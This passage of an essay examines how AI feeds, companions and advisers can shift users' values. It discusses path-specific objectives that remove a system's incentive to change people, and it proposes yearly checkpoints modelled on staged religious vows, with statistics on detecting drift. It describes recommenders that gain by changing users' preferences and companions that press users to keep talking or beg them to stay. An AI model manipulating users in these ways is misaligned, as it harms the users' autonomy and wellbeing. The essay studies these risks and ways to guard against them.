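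An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also push him away from where he started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it would make him unhappy. The AI encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

The natural baseline avoids some of this by letting a person change as he would have without the AI. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone. It also rules out any improvement that would not have happened without the AI.

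The researchers' own proposal is stricter and lets an AI influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, because ordinary Bob would object. But a conspiracy-minded Bob would object to anything that cured him, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

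They compared eight such standards, and each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be much use. Better measurement would not remove the problem, because their model already assumes that the AI knows exactly what every version of the person wants. The mathematics can't settle it either, because if the conspiracies were replaced with exercise that Bob dreads until he is used to it, the numbers could stay the same while most people's judgment changed.

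The right amount of caution probably depends on the product. People go to a tutor or a therapist to change, so a chatbot in either role would be pointless if it could do nothing they might resist now. Hardly anyone opens a video app to be changed, so it seems fair to give up the ways a feed could improve its users if that also stops it from making them worse.

### Removing the reward for a shift

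A designer can stop rewarding change instead of penalizing it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and a good outcome for it is hard to write down, as with a person's political beliefs. They train a system as if its actions could not affect the delicate part.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but someone is standing on it. The long path is worth 1. An ordinary system would push the person into the river and take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the robot's reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing them earns nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will then take the short path, because it can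 respond to a change that it has no reason to cause.

For a feed, this means calculating engagement as if Hanna's preferences had developed in some default way. The designer can assume they stayed as they were at the start, apply a rule for how such preferences usually change, or simulate what they would have been under a policy the designer trusts. In each case the recommender gets credit for finding clips that suit her but none for the extra clicks that come from changing her preferences. That would remove the advantage that the clips about cheats had over the year.

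The method doesn't stop influence that happens as a side effect. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, it slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. Users still drifted because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender shifted their preferences, which is a problem for the 2022 method because it uses random content to represent a natural shift.

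Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects tend to be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may hold for political preferences, which withstand pressure from many directions, but they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalizing. The X experiment gives some support to each view, since the feed shifted opinions on current issues but did not change party loyalty. If Hanna already watches clips about benefit cheats to the end, a recommender with no incentive to change her preferences would still have an incentive to show her more of those clips.

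### Would a penalty freeze people as they are?

The main objection to all these methods is that a system that avoids changing people also protects their prejudices and mistakes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Measured against a baseline taken before the conversations, that reduction would count as a harmful shift. The paper also cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change a person in ways she cannot foresee, and anchoring her to her present values could keep her from having those experiences. Another philosopher it cites, Richard Pettigrew, thinks a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and future values together.

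The Google DeepMind team built a mathematical model of the danger. Each user has an AI assistant that keeps a record of her values and pulls her values towards that record. At each time step, the record moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards her current values, the assistant pulls her values a fraction *α* of the way towards the record, and experience pulls them a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that suit her surroundings. If the values that suit her surroundings change at a steady rate, her own values end up (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) time steps behind.

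With the team's standard settings of 0.1 for *α* and *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. She may not notice the difference, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

This is a warning about assistants that hold people to their past values, though it comes from a model with no real users. In that model, people also do better by adapting to the norms around them. The team say that this is not a moral claim and that resisting a social change can be right. Hanna's surroundings include the feed, so responding to them more slowly might be what she needs.

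One reply to the objection is that a penalty applies to only one system. Hanna would still have her job, her friends and whatever she reads, and under the natural baseline the recommender would not be penalized for changes that came from any of them. That reply seems good to me for a video app. It gets weaker as more of what people see and hear comes through AI, because fewer influences then remain outside the restriction.

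Another reply is to keep the record up to date. Raising *λ* to 0.5 in the model cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) also favors AI that adapts as values change, but it points out that people often compromise for a while and later return to what they believe. An assistant that updated quickly could mistake a temporary compromise for a lasting change in values. Frequent updating would also keep resetting the baseline.

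In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI cannot avoid influencing people and so should not be required to. They find the 2024 paper's strict standard too conservative because following it would often mean doing nothing. They would allow a system to change what people want as long as the whole course of the change stays within certain limits. One limit is on inner conflict, meaning disagreement between a person's immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is, and values. Another is on regret, measured by how she would judge the whole course from where she ends up.

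Both limits would allow what happened to Hanna. In December she has no regrets, but the test relies on her preferences at the end, so it is open to the same problem as Bob's final preferences. She may also have less inner conflict, since she no longer feels guilty about refusing her brother.

Kanwal and Tran also want changes in values to rest on sound beliefs and be free of manipulation, which would help her more. If the clips had given her a false picture of how common benefit fraud is, the feed could fail a test of her beliefs even if she was content. The adviser would be more likely to pass, since it may have told her nothing false about her brother.

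## Scheduled checkpoints: religious vows taken in stages, and a design for AI use

A penalty on preference shifts restricts the recommender but doesn't require its user to do anything. Catholic religious orders, by contrast, set out to change what a person cares about over several years, and require her to decide at fixed times whether to continue. A rule for AI could copy this with a scheduled checkpoint, a set date on which a person reviews how a system has affected her and decides whether to keep using it.

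### Four years before a permanent promise

The rules are in the Vatican's current *Code of Canon Law*, which dates from 1983. A woman who wants to join an order starts as a novice and lives in the community for at least twelve months. The novitiate lets her experience the order's way of life and tests her suitability. It is also meant to form her "mind and heart" in the order's spirit, so the change in values is deliberate.

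If her superiors judge her suitable, she then takes vows of poverty, chastity and obedience for a fixed term. When the term ends, she can leave, renew the vows or ask to take them for life.

| Stage | Length | How she can leave | What the stage protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novitiate | 12 months to 2 years, plus up to 6 months if her superiors are in doubt | At any time | She tries the life before she promises anything |
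| Temporary vows | 3 to 6 years, or up to 9 with extensions | Freely at the end of the term; earlier only with permission, for a grave cause | She can reconsider once the novelty has gone |
| Perpetual vows | Life | With permission, for the gravest of causes | She and the order can rely on each other |

A member normally spends about four years in the order before she can promise to stay for good. If she does nothing when her temporary vows expire, she leaves. To stay, she has to ask freely, and her superiors have to judge her suitable again. Under the two sales rules, by contrast, a buyer who does nothing remains bound by the sale.

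She also still owns her property after her first vows. Before taking them, she hands its management to anyone she likes. If the order requires her to give the property up completely, that takes effect only on the day of her perpetual vows. If she leaves, the head of the order can readmit her without making her repeat the novitiate. These rules don't restore a woman's earlier values, but the property rules protect her ability to live outside the order if she decides to leave.

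The arrangement took centuries to develop. According to *Novitiate, Canon Law of*, the Council of Trent (1545–63) was the first to require a one-year novitiate for all religious. For members who are not clergy, organized formation after first vows came only with the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. Awiti (2017) explains that this formation is meant to help them reach the maturity that a permanent commitment needs.

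### A novice knows where the process leads

A novice knows from the first day what the order hopes she will become, and she lives with women who have already become it. If she doesn't like what she sees, she can go home before the community has changed her much. By the time she takes perpetual vows, she has agreed to the change under both the values she brought and the values she acquired there.

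Nobody planned the change in Hanna's values, so nobody could have described it to her in January. If she agrees to it in December, she does so with values that have already changed.

The order also has to accept her. Superiors may ask experts to assess a candidate's health, character and maturity, and they can turn away someone who very much wants to stay. An order short of recruits may be tempted to lower its standards, but it has to live for decades with anyone it accepts. A company that sells AI companions has no comparable reason to turn away a contented subscriber.

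### The person who decides has already changed

A sceptic will say that this proves little, because by the time a woman asks to take perpetual vows, the order has been forming her mind and heart for years, and it is not surprising if she wants to stay. Canon law adds to the problem by invalidating the novitiate if she is absent for more than three months, so she makes her decision from inside the community.

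Hanna would also say yes in December, for the same reason. Her checkpoint might then do some harm, because the company would have a signed record that she had reviewed its effect on her and approved.

Letting her earlier self decide would not solve this, just as it did not help Derek, the unhappy poet. A novice who had come to love a life of prayer would be bound by the judgment she made before trying it.

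The person judging the change has already undergone it, so a checkpoint can only give her evidence she would otherwise lack. She could read what she used to think, hear from someone who knew her before the change, or see how things look after some time away.

### A statement dated January

Before her first conversation with the companion, Hanna could write a page about what she thinks she owes her brother and how she feels about people who claim benefits. She could also describe changes she would be sorry to find in herself, which a questionnaire score cannot show.

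In December, the statement would show her that her views had changed, which she might otherwise deny, but not whether the change was a mistake. She might decide that she had been naive in January, and she could be right. She would also have had to guess in January which subjects would matter. If her brother had first asked for money in March, she might not have mentioned him.

There is little evidence that such records prompt reflection. *EmoTrack* (2026) describes an app that records what people watch on YouTube and their mood before and after. Interviews with eight users suggested that the app's reports prompted some reflection, though its depth varied widely. The app's developer conducted the interviews, and the app did not track values.

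Hanna should open the page with her old statement herself, at a time she expects. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews in which people objected when their companions returned to experiences they considered resolved. Hanna would probably resent a companion that brought up her January views about her brother in the middle of a chat.

### Someone who knew her before

A friend can notice things that Hanna has stopped noticing, for example that she used to ring her brother every Sunday. Hanna should name this friend in January, because by December she might well pick someone who agrees with her new views.

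Canon law relies heavily on the judgement of other people, most of whom are insiders. The director of novices must have taken perpetual vows in the same order, so she is hardly neutral. But canon law also forbids superiors, who have power over a member's future, to induce her to reveal her conscience to them, and this safeguard is worth copying. She may still do so on her own initiative.

Hanna's friend would also be an imperfect witness. By December the two see less of each other. The friend may have changed in the same direction too, even if she has never opened the video app. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that social media can change a person's social life and the wider culture even if she abstains, when almost everyone around her uses it. If half the ward has grown harsher about benefit claimants, Hanna's friend may not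 find Hanna harsh.

### What four weeks without Facebook changed

A wash-out period is a time away from an influence before anyone judges its effect. The most useful evidence comes from a randomized experiment in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their wellbeing improved, but they knew less about the news.

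The effects after the experiment are more relevant to a checkpoint. People who had taken the break continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and they valued it less. The researchers suggest that the usual methods may therefore overstate how much people gain from Facebook. So a person who decides about a service while using it daily may rate it more highly than she would after a month without it.

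That doesn't mean the later answer is the true one. People who give up running for a month may also run less afterwards and value it less, and few of us would say they had discovered that running was never worth much. But the two answers differ, and someone who never takes a break gets only one of them.

A much larger follow-up gives reason for modest expectations. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid a random 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks off.

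The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. These results concern emotional state, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2020 findings about later use and value.

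The follow-up also shows that a break can fail when people switch to other apps. Software on some participants' phones recorded which apps they used. Leaving Facebook cut their time on it by 37 minutes a day but cut their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut their time on it by 20 minutes a day and made no detectable difference to their total time on apps. Hanna could easily spend a break from one AI companion talking to another.

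Shorter breaks may also help. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* found that young adults who cut their social media use for one week had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia. Loneliness did not change significantly, and nobody knows how long the benefits lasted.

None of these studies tested whether people's earlier moral values came back. The X experiment suggests they might not, since opinions showed no sign of returning seven weeks after people stopped using the algorithm. But a break can remove the immediate effect of a conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that sessions with a language model shifted the values people said mattered to them towards a more personal focus, even when the model only helped them think and never mentioned values. The shift was about as large as the effect of deliberate attempts to influence values, but it had faded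 by the next task.

That is some comfort for Hanna, because influence that fades so quickly has little chance to build up. It could also make values hard to measure, since a person's answers may depend on what they were doing a few minutes earlier.

### A yearly checkpoint for a companion

Existing papers already propose parts of a checkpoint. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies track signs of harm, such as withdrawal from other people, so they can intervene early. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI "value-stewardship agents", which would help people pursue their near-term goals without eroding their other values. A checkpoint could combine such tracking with a dated statement, a friend and a break. The combination is untested, and the durations below are guesses that a trial could improve.

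| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | Hanna answers a questionnaire on several days, writes her page and names a friend |
| Two weeks before the anniversary | She answers the questionnaire again, and then the companion pauses for 14 days |
| The last days of the break | She answers it once more, then opens her January page and talks to her friend if she wants to |
| The anniversary | She continues, continues with different settings, or stops |

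**The record.** The questionnaire uses the same wording every time, and Hanna keeps her January answers no matter how many later ones she adds. She looks at them only after giving her new answers, because she might otherwise adjust the new ones to match. The record can't restore her old values, but it also lists the people she was in touch with in January and how often she saw them, so she can call them.

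The break lasts fourteen days, which is shorter than the Facebook break but matches the break from AI assistants that made ChatGPT users less lonely. The end date is fixed and the company keeps the companion exactly as it was, since losing one without warning can hurt people badly. Hanna could postpone the break after a bereavement, for instance, and a user in crisis should get help at any point in the schedule. She can answer the questionnaire before and after the break to see whether her answers depend on recent contact.

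**The questions.** They should cover more than satisfaction:

- How far do people in trouble deserve help, and what do you owe a relative who keeps asking for money?
- What share of benefit claims do you think are fraudulent? (Hanna then sees the official figure and answers the previous question again, which helps to separate her values from her beliefs about the facts.)
- Do you spend more time with your companion than you intended, and does it feel irreplaceable?
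- Whom have you seen less of this year, and do you mind?
- Have you taken on a view from an AI that later didn't sit right, or that clashed with your own experience?
- If next year changed you as much again in the same direction, would you want that?

The question about time and irreplaceability adapts questions that Hwang and colleagues asked users of AI companions. The question about views that didn't sit right comes from the signs of distorted values that Sharma and colleagues told their model to look for in Claude's conversations. They told the model to ignore regret that users blamed on something other than the AI, because they wanted to know what the AI had caused. A checkpoint can count that regret too, because it is meant to help a person think.

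A novice knows from the start where she is heading, and the last question gives Hanna a little of that knowledge. She may be content with who she is in December and still dislike the direction in which she is changing.

The companion should not run its own review. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man said his companion's words had made him feel better, which might have been a natural place to stop, but it pressed him to tell it more. When another left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear all about his day that night. A product that behaves this way has a conflict of interest in reviewing whether someone should keep using it.

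A neutral AI from another company would avoid the commercial conflict, but talking to a language model can still shift the priorities people report. *Full-Stack Alignment* also leaves open how to reliably tell an agent's genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. A plain form with fixed wording is duller but safer. An independent organization, such as a consumer body, could run it and set one annual review date for all of Hanna's AI services. Three separate reviews would mostly repeat the same questions, because her answers reflect every influence on her.

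Canon law treats a vow as invalid if it was made because of force, grave fear or malice. The equivalent for AI use would be to cancel and repeat any checkpoint at which an AI companion had sent messages begging the user to stay.

If she ignores the review, the companion stays paused, with everything saved, until she completes it. This follows the religious default, except that she loses nothing permanently and nobody can reject her. The review has no pass mark, so she may give the same answers as last year in ten minutes and carry on.

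**Privacy.** Users think of companion chats as something like a diary, according to *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026). One person deleted an account because the company wanted to use such conversations for training. A dated list of what someone cares about is even more sensitive, because it would be useful to anyone trying to influence her. Hanna should therefore keep her answers on her own device, and the company would learn only that she had completed the review. This follows the canon-law safeguard, since whoever controls her access should not press her to reveal her thoughts. She can separately agree to give researchers anonymous scores.

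The break is harder to arrange with an AI adviser. Many people need an assistant for work, and to stop only the personal advice, a company would have to read and sort every message. It could instead switch off the assistant's memory of the user for two weeks and ask her to take personal questions to people she knows. She could easily ignore that request, so the checkpoint would rely more on the statement and the friend.

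Many adults would find the checkpoints patronizing. Most of these adults may not have changed in any way that they or anyone else would regret, and they would still lose their AI companion for two weeks a year. People may also learn to click through the form, as they do with cookie banners. Before a government required checkpoints, it would be sensible to assign them to some users at random and find out whether those users made different decisions from other users and were later glad of them.

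### How little one person's score can show

The questionnaire gives Hanna something to think about, but it is poor at detecting drift in one person. Retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions when nothing about them has changed. If it is 0.75 for a questionnaire about values, a quarter of the variance in scores is noise, and the typical error in one score is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 standard deviations (SD).

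A change is the difference between two scores, each with a typical error of 0.5 SD, so the typical error in the change is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 SD. To be distinguishable from noise at the usual 5% level, a person's score has to move 1.96 times that amount, or 1.39 SD. Hanna's score moves a steady 0.02 SD a week, or 1.04 SD in a year, so she would need about 70 weeks to reach 1.39 SD.

She can improve matters by answering the questionnaire several times at each end and averaging. The figures below assume that the errors are independent.

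| Questionnaires at each end | Smallest change that stands out | Chance of detecting a true change of 1.04 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 SD | 31% |
| 2 | 0.98 SD | 55% |
| 4 | 0.69 SD | 84% |

The errors won't be fully independent, since a bad month at work could affect all four December answers. Spreading the answers over several weeks would help.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with a baseline rule that fires automatically at 0.5 SD. The rule worked well when each score had an error of 0.2 SD. With an error of 0.5 SD, it would fire for about 48% of people who had not changed if they took one questionnaire at each end, and for about 16% if they took four at each end. A regulator should therefore not let one person's score trigger a penalty or a forced stop. The date should trigger the checkpoint, and Hanna should treat her score as a prompt for reflection.

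### Detecting small drift takes a group that stayed away

Researchers can detect much smaller changes by comparing averages, because individual errors largely cancel out. For an average shift of 0.12 SD, the size that X's algorithm produced, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.12² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. A change in one person's score would have to be more than ten times as large to be detectable.

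If everyone also answers the questionnaire at the start, the researchers can adjust for those answers. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of scores, they would need only about 480 people in each group. Dropout raises the number to recruit. The year-long survey of Character.AI users reached 37% of its original participants the second time. At that rate, a study that needed 1,090 people in each group at the end would have to recruit about 2,900 for each.

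The comparison group is a holdout group, and companies can maintain one for years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, analysed a nine-year experiment in which Facebook showed no advertisements in the feeds of a random subset of users. In a sample of 53,083 people, users with and without advertisements did not differ significantly in how much they gained from Facebook. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. The study did not ask about moral values, but a company could presumably use the same method to withhold autoplay for a year and ask users about their values.

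Ideally, the holdout group's members have never used the system. A group of existing users would have the same weakness as the Meta study of feed algorithms, which could not detect a lasting change that had happened before it began. Felton gives the example of a teenager who has learned from social media to compare herself with others, and who may keep the habit after she quits. A company could form such a group by choosing some new accounts at random and giving them a feature a year later than everyone else. That is much easier with a new feature than with chatbots in general, because people who have never used a chatbot are becoming hard to find.

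Even a perfect holdout group of individuals would miss effects that spread from person to person. Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, so that participants and their friends are in the same position. He suggests these trials could also show the effects of widespread access to generative AI. They need more participants, because people who live or study together tend to resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in answers lay between towns, and 100 people took part from each town, the number needed in each arm of the trial would rise from 1,090 to about 3,250, or 33 towns.

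A gradual launch can provide such a comparison at little extra cost. Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used this staggered timing and found that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 40% more than the improvement from giving up Facebook in 2020, but the site had changed so much by then that the gap may not reflect any difference between joining and leaving. A company that launched a new AI companion region by region could ask people in every region the same questions about their values before and after it arrived.

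Hanna could learn from a holdout study how far a year of the feed moves people like her, and in which direction. She cannot tell from her own score whether the feed moved her. At the checkpoint, she would have the study's figure beside her January page when she decided whether to go on.
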